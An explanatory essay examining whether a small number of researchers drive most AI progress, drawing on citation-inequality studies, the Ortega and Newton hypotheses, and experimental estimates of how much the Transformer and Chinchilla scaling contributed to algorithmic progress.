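# Whether a few researchers produce most advances in AI, and how commercial funding affects progress

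## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means designing, training and testing computer systems that perform tasks such as writing, translation and programming. Private companies now train the most capable of these systems, and they compete hard for researchers. This competition reflects a view that progress comes from a small group of people who have the ideas, while most technical staff carry those ideas out. If that is right, a company that doubles its staff may make much less than double the progress, and commercial pressure on that small group may matter a great deal.

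Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described the view as a bet. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) quotes him telling a television interviewer that companies hope superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) needs only "a handful of algorithmic ideas" and a "medium-sized handful of people who can figure them out". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on a podcast in June 2026 that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers are enough for meaningful advances, according to *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026). Meta had already acted on a similar belief. Its core AI group reportedly had about 50 members in September 2025, and Zuckerberg compared it to a boat in which everyone has to contribute (Fortune, 2025).

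These statements come from employers with a stake in the claim. Altman was explaining a market in which rivals were bidding for his staff, and Zuckerberg was talking about Biohub, the medical research organisation that he and his wife Priscilla Chan want AI researchers to join. Testing the claim requires defining some terms first.

A fundamental advance is a new method or finding that later systems build on. The usual example in AI is the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most current language models use in some form. The standard shipping container is an example outside AI. Once ports, railways and lorry makers had agreed on it, they based their later work on it. Implementation is the coding, tuning, data work and engineering that turn an idea into a working system. For the container, this included the cranes, wagons, dock layouts and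 timetables needed to make it useful.

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Researchers may have to wait to test most of their new ideas because compute is limited and also needed to serve customers. A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models. An ordinary software company can generally adapt existing models but cannot afford to develop the most capable ones.

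### Three claims in one

As people usually put it, the view runs together three separate claims:

1. Concentration: a small share of researchers makes most of the fundamental advances.
2. Irreplaceability: if those researchers stopped work, others could not soon do the same.
3. Weak returns: extra money and staff therefore add less to progress than their numbers suggest.

Much of the difficulty sits in the word "therefore".

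The claim that a few researchers produce most advances in AI implies a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small share of people or items accounts for a large share of the total. Among a hundred novelists, for example, one may have sold more copies than the other ninety-nine together. Height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest of a hundred adults contributes barely more than one per cent of their combined height. To test concentration in AI, one would list the advances, assign each to the people who made it, and work out what share the top one or ten per cent of researchers produced. Assigning advances to people is contentious because most of the work is joint.

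Irreplaceability concerns a person's counterfactual impact, which no such list records. Counterfactual impact is the difference a person's work made, compared with what would have happened without that person. Someone who drives a stranded friend home from a party has helped the friend. But if three other guests had offered a lift, the friend would have got home anyway, so the driver's counterfactual impact is close to zero.

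In *notfnofn's Shortform*, a forum user suggests a way to measure irreplaceability. Suppose someone who knows the history of every researcher at the top laboratories can choose *n* of them to quit, with the aim of slowing progress as much as possible, and the laboratories can hire replacements immediately. The question is how large *n* must be to halve the speed of frontier progress over the next year. An answer in the dozens would vindicate the claim that progress depends on a handful of people, while an answer in the thousands would refute it, however many famous papers the departing researchers had written.

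A few researchers can produce most advances without being irreplaceable. A football team's penalty taker scores nearly all its penalties because the team gives him nearly all of them, and when he is injured, a teammate may do about as well. Altman himself seems to think that a few people may make the remaining discoveries without being the only ones who could. In the same interview, Ma reports, he said that some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names", while tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in the world were probably capable of the work. Zuckerberg's remark that a dozen good researchers are enough also doesn't establish whether an employer needs one particular dozen.

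Irreplaceability can also be true when weak returns is false. Suppose only one surgeon in a hospital can perform a certain operation. Hiring nurses and anaesthetists and opening a second theatre won't produce another such surgeon, but it may let the existing one operate twice as often. Money could similarly help the best AI researchers do more by buying compute for their experiments and hiring engineers to handle implementation. According to The Information, Zuckerberg has implied that Meta's spending on data centres lets it offer more compute per researcher than its rivals can.

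Adding researchers can bring little benefit even when they are all equally talented. A bakery with two ovens and forty excellent bakers gains little from hiring forty more, because the ovens limit how much it can bake. Evidence that extra researchers add little therefore does not by itself show that a few researchers matter most.

Of the three claims, concentration can be true whether or not the other two are, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who produce 100 useful ideas a year, and five of them produce 80. The laboratory then doubles its staff. If the newcomers are the same mix as the old staff, they include five more prolific people and the yearly total rises to 200. If everyone that prolific was already working in the field before the money arrived, the newcomers resemble the other ninety-five, and the total rises only to about 121. Suppose instead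 that the five leave. If their colleagues would have found 70 of the 80 ideas within the year anyway, the laboratory loses 10. If they would have found none, it loses 80.

The example also shows that credit, pay and counterfactual impact are different, though discussions of star researchers tend to treat them as one thing. Credit depends on a field's customs about whose name goes on a paper. Pay depends on how many employers are bidding for a person as well as on what that person produces. Neither measures counterfactual impact, which is how much would have been different without that person.

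### Where ideas, experiments and engineering enter

Knowing how a language model is made helps show who might be doing what. A language model is a program with adjustable values, called parameters, often many billions of them, which are set by training. The program takes a stretch of text, predicts the next fragment of a word, and compares its prediction with the actual one. A standard procedure then works out which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts the parameter slightly that way. After trillions of fragments and weeks or months on thousands of chips, these small shifts produce a model that can continue almost any text. Further training turns it into an assistant. Staff supply examples of good answers, and the model attempts tasks that a person or another program can score, while the parameters shift towards whatever scored well.

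An idea, as used here, is a proposal to change this process. Before the Transformer, leading language networks mostly worked through a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer can relate each word directly to the others, which suits chips that perform many calculations at once. The mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each fragment of text, so a much larger model needs little more computation to run. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives both as examples of rare ideas that greatly reduce the resources the work requires.

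Researchers run experiments because nobody can tell whether a proposed change works just by thinking about it. A researcher might train two small models on the same data with the same compute, one with the change and one without, and compare their errors. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at larger sizes, since a trick that improves a small model may do nothing for a big one. Each trial uses compute that another trial could have used, so somebody has to choose which ones to run. Clark observes that a lot of AI research consists of running variations on existing experiments with different settings. Intuition helps in picking the settings, but a program can also search through them.

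Engineering supports both. Engineers clean and filter the text, write the code that splits one model across thousands of chips, and find out why a training run failed. They also write kernels, the low-level routines that fit operations such as matrix multiplication to a particular chip. Kernels help determine how much useful work the laboratory gets from its hardware.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks most of the field's progress comes from engineering, though this is an insider's description rather than a count of advances. In his account, people take a system that performs well, scale up part of it, such as the data or compute, see what breaks, find an engineering fix, and scale it up again. He thinks very little of this needs an insight from far outside the usual thinking, and he quotes Thomas Edison's line about one per cent inspiration and ninety-nine per cent perspiration.

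It also exposes a problem with counting advances. If later systems build on a fix that lets a model grow tenfold, the fix is a fundamental advance by the definition above, even if the person who found it was debugging at the time. A historian who classifies such fixes as implementation will find few advances and few authors, far fewer than if they were classified as ideas.

### Ortega and Newton

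The debate over whether a few researchers produce most scientific advances is older than AI. In a chapter on scientific specialists in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science has advanced in great part through the work of men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He argued that scientific methods had become so solid that an investigator could confine himself to one small section of a subject, apply the method as one operates a machine, and get abundant results without a rigorous grasp of what they meant or rested on. He described much of physics and biology as "mechanical work of the mind" that almost anyone could do.

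Later writers drew the Ortega hypothesis from this passage. As *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) states it, research at the top cannot succeed without a mass of middling researchers underneath, like the tip of an iceberg. The paper contrasts this with the Newton hypothesis, that a small number of scientists produce the important work and build mainly on earlier important work. The name comes from Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Sociologists have tried to decide between the two hypotheses by tracing which papers cite which, beginning with *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972).

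The Ortega hypothesis is a rather poor description of Ortega y Gasset's own view. Earlier in the chapter, he distinguishes the founding of physics from its development. Newton and others of his time founded it through an effort of unification, while developing it required specialists. In this account, the mediocre many work inside a structure that a few exceptional people built, and Altman and Zuckerberg seem to believe something similar about their own laboratories. But under the Newton hypothesis the work inside the structure is close to dispensable, whereas Ortega thought a great part of the progress came from it.

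Bornmann and colleagues mention a further possibility, that advances result largely from luck. Turner and Chubin named this the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, after the biblical book that says time and chance happen to everyone. It deserves more attention in the AI debate than it gets. If many capable people each try something and a few happen to succeed, the record will show most advances concentrated among a few names. Yet those few may be no more likely than their colleagues to make the next advance, in which case a company that hires them at great expense will have paid for past luck.

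### What depends on the answer

The claim matters most directly for forecasts of AI progress. The researcher Carl Shulman has given one argument for expecting rapid progress: the field is running through orders of magnitude of resources far faster than it did for most of its history, so each year covers more of the range in which the amount needed for general AI might lie. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* replies that this part of the argument is valid only if all the necessary inputs are growing, not only chips. In the essay's view, one such input is the number of great thinkers doing original work on the nature of intelligence, which has grown only somewhat, in part because many new researchers are correlated with one another.

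Clark takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks AI systems cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but he also thinks progress is mostly engineering. He therefore expects systems that can do the engineering to improve themselves anyway, though more slowly than inventive systems would. He sees a more than 60 per cent chance that AI research and development will be able to run without human involvement by the end of 2028. Someone who thinks most progress comes from rare ideas has reason to give a lower estimate.

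The question also matters to investors, because the answer affects what they own. If leading researchers are irreplaceable, a laboratory can lose much of its value when they resign. Fortune reported that one member of Meta's core group went back to OpenAI after less than a month. If others can replace the leading researchers, more of the value lies in chips, data and a working organisation. High pay is not evidence of which view employers hold, since it can make sense to pay for stars on a modest chance that they matter when their pay is a small share of total spending. Zuckerberg has argued, according to The Information, that even very large sums for the best researchers are small beside the overall investment in data centres. Fifty packages of $100 million would come to $5 billion, against planned spending in the hundreds of billions.

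Governments and foundations that want faster research have to decide whether to support an elite or a broad base of researchers, and Bornmann and colleagues had this policy question in mind. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that leading researchers are not the only talent behind AI but calls their role "paramount". It studies their careers to learn how to cultivate more of them.

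The scarcity of AI researchers seems to offer a way to slow AI down or steer it. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues that technical staff at AI laboratories have unusual influence because they are in short supply and enormous demand, and that they often care about different things than their chief executives do. How much they could achieve by refusing to work depends on how hard they are to replace. If frontier research depends on a few dozen people, their refusal could delay it. But a walkout would mostly change who does the work if thousands of others could take over within months, and anyone hoping to slow research would then do better to focus on the supply of chips.

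## How unequal scientific contributions are

Publishers and libraries keep much better records of who wrote what than of who made a difference, so studies of concentration usually count either papers or citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. Two common measures of how unequally these are distributed are the share of the total that belongs to the top 1 per cent of authors and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

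### Lotka, Price and Pareto

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors who have written *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If the rule held exactly, about 61 per cent of authors would have just one paper. The exponent varies somewhat between fields. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley reported a similar skew within two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Brookhaven, where most scientists published very little and progressively fewer published more.

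Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed that half of a field's papers are written by a number of people equal to the square root of its total number of authors. Under this rule, known as Price's law, ten people write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people write half in a field of 10,000. The rule fits large fields badly. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, studied about 4 million authors and 26 million papers from 2000 to 2015. The square root of 4 million is 2,000, so Price's law implies that 2,000 people wrote half of those papers. Each would have written about 6,500 papers in sixteen years, or more than one a day.

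Price's law follows from Lotka's only if nothing limits how much one person can write. In a field of 10,000 authors, the most prolific would have to write about 6,000 papers. If nobody writes more than 100, Lotka's law implies that about 750 authors produce half the papers, rather than the 100 authors Price's law predicts.

The Pareto distribution gives a more flexible description. In it, the fraction of people who have more than some amount *x* falls as 1/*x*^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. As long as α is greater than 1, the share of the total held by the top fraction *p* is

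share = *p*^(1 − 1/α)

The threshold that only a fraction *p* of people exceed is *p*^(−1/α) times the minimum. In a Pareto distribution, the average among people above any threshold is a fixed multiple of that threshold, so the top group's average is also *p*^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying this by the group's size, *p*, gives the formula.

With α = 2, the top 1 per cent hold 0.01^0.5, or a tenth of the total. With α = 1.16, the exponent is about 0.14 and the top 1 per cent hold about 53 per cent. The second case is the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the people account for four-fifths of the total. A fairly modest change in α therefore raises the top 1 per cent's share from a tenth to about half.

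α is easy to confuse with Lotka's exponent but is one lower, because Lotka counted authors with exactly *n* papers, while α describes authors with more than *n*. Lotka's exponent of 2 therefore corresponds to α = 1, where the formula breaks down and assigns the whole total to any top group, however small. Real output can't be that concentrated, because authors have limited time to write papers.

An 80/20 split also doesn't determine the share held by the top 1 per cent, which has to be measured directly. *Concentration of the Most-Cited Papers in the Scientific Literature* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes citations to articles as following a log-normal distribution, with 20 per cent of articles receiving 80 per cent of citations. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, and the extreme tail is thinner than in a Pareto distribution. A log-normal distribution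 with an 80/20 split gives the top 1 per cent about 26 per cent of the total, half what a Pareto distribution with the same split gives them.

### What the citation studies found

In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole looked up whose work was cited in the most-cited paper of each of 84 physicists. About 60 per cent of the citations went to physicists at nine leading departments, which employed 21 per cent of the profession. About 70 per cent went to physicists with at least one award, who made up 26 per cent of the profession. Physicists who wrote less influential papers also relied mostly on the work of eminent colleagues. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might train far fewer people without slowing its progress.

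Concentration alone does not establish this conclusion. Some of the work that leading physicists cited came from people outside the elite, so the Coles had to argue that others could easily have done it. They thought it would be much harder to replace Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle physicist, than somebody he cited once. That may well be true, but their citation data cannot test what would have happened without a particular scientist.

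Stephen Cole later found evidence against his own conclusion. In 1985 he and a colleague, Meyer, studied physicists who became assistant professors between 1963 and 1975, a period in which hiring rose and then fell. If the additional recruits had been mostly weak, the proportion who went on to receive citations should have dropped as hiring grew, but it barely changed. Hiring more physicists therefore seems to have produced more good ones, roughly in proportion. Contributions were still very unequal, since 45 per cent of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations over eleven years.

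Bornmann and colleagues ran a much larger test of the Ortega and Newton hypotheses. They examined the articles and conference papers that 6,578 journals published in 2003, including 248,812 in the life sciences and 366,974 in the physical sciences, which include computer science. They sorted these papers, and the earlier papers they cited, by how many citations each received within five years. The more citations a paper received, the more it drew on the top 1 per cent of earlier papers, whereas the Ortega hypothesis predicts that highly cited and ordinary papers draw equally on middling work. *Highly-Cited Papers are More Likely to Cite Highly-Cited Papers* (2010), a blog post, estimates from the study's chart that top papers in the life sciences gave more than half their references to other top papers, while papers in the bottom half gave less than a fifth of theirs to top papers. The gap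 was much smaller in the physical sciences.

To test whether authors simply cite whatever is already famous, Bornmann and colleagues looked only at references to papers from 2002, whose later fame the citing authors could not have known when they wrote. The pattern hardly changed. This is a good check, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the pattern comes from crowded topics, where people cite one another and receive many citations whether or not any of them is a giant. In an extreme case from the pandemic, Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues (2022) found in *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* that 98 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2020 and 2021 were about COVID-19.

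Nielsen and Andersen measured how concentrated citations are among authors in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. The top 1 per cent of authors received 14 per cent of citations in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2015, while the Gini coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.70. The 2015 figures fit a log-normal distribution better than a Pareto one. A log-normal distribution with a Gini of 0.70 gives the top 1 per cent about 19 per cent of citations, whereas a Pareto distribution that gives them 21 per cent has a Gini of only about 0.49.

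Part of the rise may come from how inequality is measured. *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations* (Kim, Adolph and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to show that changes in the publishing environment can bias the Gini coefficient and similar measures. Nielsen and Andersen tried to guard against this kind of problem by resampling each year's authors to match the size of the 2000 sample and by repeating the analysis on a fixed set of journals.

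For the claim about a few researchers, though, the level of inequality matters more than the trend. The top one per cent of the 4 million authors, about 40,000 people, received a fifth of the citations in 2015. This is very unequal, but far from a couple of dozen people producing most of the advances.

Someone who believes that a couple of dozen researchers produce most advances could answer that most citations go to routine work, and that fundamental advances are rarer and more concentrated. There is some evidence for this. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans estimated in 2014 that about 15 million scientists had published something between 1996 and 2011, and that only 1 per cent of them had published every year. Members of this group were named on about 40 per cent of all papers, but on 87 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations. But the group contains about 150,000 scientists, and being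 named on a paper is weak evidence of having made the advance in it.

### Luck and lasting ability

Under the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, luck alone could produce a record this skewed. The best-known attempt to separate luck from ability is *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang et al., 2016). It followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years, and measured each of their papers by its citations in the first ten years after publication.

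Their first finding was that a physicist's most-cited paper could fall anywhere in the sequence of that person's papers. When they shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited one looked the same. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career because they publish more papers then. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had made him retire.

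This might suggest that success is a lottery in which productive scientists hold more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested such a model and rejected it, because physicists differed persistently in how well their papers did. They proposed instead that

citations = *Q* × *p*

where *p* is the luck of the individual paper, drawn from the same distribution for everybody, and *Q* is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same from paper to paper. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

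On a logarithmic scale, the product of luck and *Q* becomes a sum, so the variation between papers splits into two parts. The variance of luck was 0.93 and that of *Q* was 0.21, so luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in how well individual papers do.

Luck accounts for less of the difference between scientists' most-cited papers than between single papers. Among scientists who have each written thirty papers, which is about typical for the sample, almost everyone has had a few lucky ones, and luck varies much less between their luckiest papers than between single papers. Given the variances above, luck and *Q* contribute about equally to differences in these scientists' most-cited papers. Scientists with a higher *Q* also gain more citations for their best paper by writing more. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the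 best one, and doubling that output adds only seven. A physicist with a *Q* of 10 and the same output can expect 250 citations for the best one, and doubling the output adds more than 50.

Among 823 physicists with at least fifty papers, *Q* in the first half of a career matched *Q* in the second half, within chance variation, in 95 per cent of cases. An employer might take this as a reason to pay for a strong record. However, the single famous paper that gets a researcher noticed hardly affects *Q*. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) also points out that *Q* captures differences between scientists rather than changes within a career, so the model leaves out good and bad spells.

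Sinatra and colleagues call *Q* ability. They acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected something else, and that they do not know how much it depends on a scientist's education, institution or subfield. Their sample also leaves out people who quit science early.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that reputation alone could produce much of the pattern. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Later authors mostly copied citations from earlier papers, and were more likely to copy citations to scientists who were already highly cited. In a typical run, one scientist had three of the 25 most-cited papers. By pure chance, a scientist would have exactly three only 0.2 per cent of the time, but in more than half of his runs somebody had at least three. Simkin adds that Sinatra and colleagues drew one of their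 pure-chance curves incorrectly, and that correcting it improves the lottery model's performance, though it still does worse than *Q*.

Simkin's model is a useful warning, but it does not explain everything that *Q* explains. His simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so the model does not cover how careers develop. If reputation were the main reason papers succeed, a scientist's later papers should do better than earlier ones as the reputation grew, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend.

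Simkin's model is based on cumulative advantage, sometimes called the Matthew effect, in which each citation makes the next one more likely. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tested this idea in 2013 using appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which are a great honour in American biomedicine. An appointment cannot improve a paper already in print, so extra citations to old papers should reflect status. They found about one extra citation per paper, with nearly all of the effect on papers from the year before the appointment. This effect is small, but people in line for such an honour already have reputations, and status may matter more for unknown researchers.

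Citations track something that experts value. The Coles found that physicists who would win a Nobel Prize between 1961 and 1965 averaged 62 citations in the 1961 index, against 5.5 for other scientists, so the prize cannot explain most of the gap. The match is weaker in mathematics. Simkin found only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in the field, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, was not on it. But 6 is still far more than chance would give, since under 1 per cent of mathematicians are on the list.

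### Teams, tools and software

Even if citations measured a paper's value perfectly, one would still have to divide that value among its authors. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer has eight authors. Full counting credits each of them with all of its citations, while fractional counting credits each with an eighth. Neither method shows who had the idea, who made it work, or who ran the research group.

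Teams can increase measured concentration even if individual contributions stay the same. A senior scientist who leads a laboratory of thirty may appear on every paper it produces, while each junior member appears on two or three. The University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'* mentions the growing number of researchers in secondary roles on large projects as one possible reason for the rise in concentration that Nielsen and Andersen found, though they did not test the causes. Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with an algorithm that gives co-authors unequal shares of the credit, and their findings about *Q* held. But the algorithm has to infer those shares from published records because there is no record of what each co-author contributed.

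Other contributions are never cited. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss technical support, which matters because Ortega was writing about experimental science. Citations also miss much of the software that AI research runs on. Somebody who fixes a slow data pipeline may save every researcher in a laboratory a week, but no later paper will cite the fix.

Uncited influence could be even more concentrated than cited influence. Biologists use the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, without citing its inventors each time, and AI researchers do the same with backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a network's parameters. Fully crediting such methods would raise a few people further above the rest, while fully crediting maintenance and debugging would spread credit more widely. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

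### The missing figures for AI

None of these studies gives the top 1 per cent's share of citations in AI or machine learning, let alone their share of fundamental advances. In Nielsen and Andersen's tables, computer and information sciences appear to account for only about 15,000 of the 26 million papers. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so a study based on journals will miss most of their work. Sinatra and colleagues checked their results in six disciplines besides physics, but not in computer science.

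Applying another field's figure to AI is risky. *Citation Elites in Polytheistic and Umbrella Disciplines* (Kladakis, Mongeon and Bloch, 2024) compared researchers at Danish and British universities and found the most concentration in physics and the least in biology in both countries. This suggests that a field's own habits matter a good deal, and AI could resemble either physics or biology.

The closest author-level evidence is from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. *The Growing Divide in Scientific Attention* (Wang, Huang and Bu, 2025) mapped who cites whom in that field, nanoscience and chemical physics, and found that core authors cited one another four to five times as much as chance would predict. This is evidence of a close-knit elite in one part of computing, but it does not measure the elite's share of contributions, and human-computer interaction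 is quite different from training language models.

Figures for institutions are easier to find, but they don't measure how unequal individual contributions are. In *High and Rising Institutional Concentration of Award-Winning Economists*, Freeman, Xie and colleagues (2024) traced the careers of nearly 6,000 winners of 170 academic awards in 18 fields. In every field except economics, the winners had generally become more spread out across institutions. Yet citations became more concentrated among individual authors between 2000 and 2015, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. A company or university with a large share of AI citations may owe them to one person or to many. Even good figures for individual AI authors would miss work that frontier laboratories choose not to publish.

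## How much of AI's algorithmic progress came from a few ideas

Experiments can measure how much a method improved AI models, which citation counts cannot do. Suppose a model built with an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some level of performance, and one built with a new method needs 100. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Performance usually means how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Combining the gains from every method adopted over a decade gives a measure of algorithmic progress. Researchers can then ask what share of that progress each idea contributed, though this does not identify who had the idea.

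### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a formula in which a model's prediction error falls as it gets larger and trains on more text:

error = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants. They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more each year, and estimated the rate of increase that fit the results. At that rate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Continuing at that pace from 2014 to 2023 reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

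Ho and colleagues warn that their data show no gain even half that large. Their method also can't reliably separate the effects of individual ideas, because it attributes any progress not explained by model size and data to the passage of time. They separately estimated that the Transformer produced a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. If that estimate is right, the other four-fifths presumably came from many smaller ideas.

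### Rebuilding the decade from its parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for those smaller ideas and mostly failed to find them. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival camps. The figures below come from the revised version of the paper unless otherwise stated.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see what it contributes. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. The modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave a gain of 1.67 over an older one. Moving a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range gave a gain of 1.87. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a newer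 activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. Different schedules for how fast the model learns made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

Even these modest figures overstate the total gain. The separate measurements predicted that the modern versions of four components would together produce a gain of 3.55, but when the team reverted all four at once, the actual gain was 1.33. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

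At this small scale, moving from the leading pre-Transformer design to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates give further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which cut text into fragments. Together these multiply to about 76, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

Accounting for scale closes most of the gap. The older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads word by word and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it and other word-by-word designs, links words directly through an operation called attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for each fragment of text: a query, a key and a value. It compares a fragment's query with the keys of the fragments before it to give each of them a relevance score. It then turns the scores into weights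 that sum to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

error − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early Transformer. This small difference compounds. If the Transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times as much compute as before, to match it. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

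The researchers extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a large training run in 2023, and arrived at a total gain of 3,360. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them by how many doublings each one contributes. A gain of 8 followed by a gain of 2 makes 16, which is four doublings, and three of those came from the first step. The same calculation for the 3,360 gives:

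| Change | Gain | Doublings (log₂ of gain) | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total (rounded) | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the paper's headline figure of 88 per cent.

Chinchilla rebalancing is a change in how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOPs, so with the same compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a rule that put most of any added compute into size. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 5.4 times as many parameters and train on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by a little over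 three times each for the same increase in compute, and demonstrated it with a model named Chinchilla. Models built under the older rule had been too big and trained on too little text. Ho and colleagues separately calculated a gain of 2 to 4 from the correction, which agrees well with 3.7.

### How sturdy the 88 per cent is

The largest model in these scaling runs had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Reaching 2023 compute budgets from there means extending the curve across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to about 35,900. When they also let the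 curves depart from the measured results, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

The same two ideas accounted for most of the progress in both versions, so their ranking is much more secure than the figure of 3,360. The comparison may be biased in the Transformer's favour, because the field has spent years learning to tune Transformers at large scale and very few people have done this for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might scale better than the one in the study.

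The share also depends on what the total includes. The 3,360 excludes gains from data and tokenizers, because the researchers ran no experiments on either. Including them at the rough published factors of 3 and 1.6 raises the total to about 16,000 and lowers the two ideas' share to 74 per cent. The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also be larger than the factor of 2 used here. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers that estimate it at 7 and 20 with large amounts of compute.

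Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the earlier estimate of 22,000 and find a factor of 6.5 unexplained. This probably understates the gap, because their reconstruction starts in 2012, while Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000 from 2014. Halving compute needs every eight months for all eleven years would give about 93,000, leaving a factor of nearly 28 unexplained. Either the earlier estimate is too high, or a lot of progress came from sources that nobody has identified, possibly many small improvements by many people.

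The study also stops at 2023. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, laboratories have trained models to reason at length before they answer, largely by rewarding correct solutions. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. Reasoning training could be another single idea with a very large effect, or it might equally be a combination of many smaller ones. Nobody has tested its parts separately, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the earlier methods.

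### Newer rates, and the part that is data

The number of estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress has grown since 2024, but they have not converged. Ho and colleagues' result amounts to a factor of about 3 a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction to 2.1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, estimates 6, or about 9 for only the most efficient models. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. This guess includes the training that follows the initial learning from text, which the estimates of 3 and 2.1 leave out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that published rates differ by an order of magnitude.

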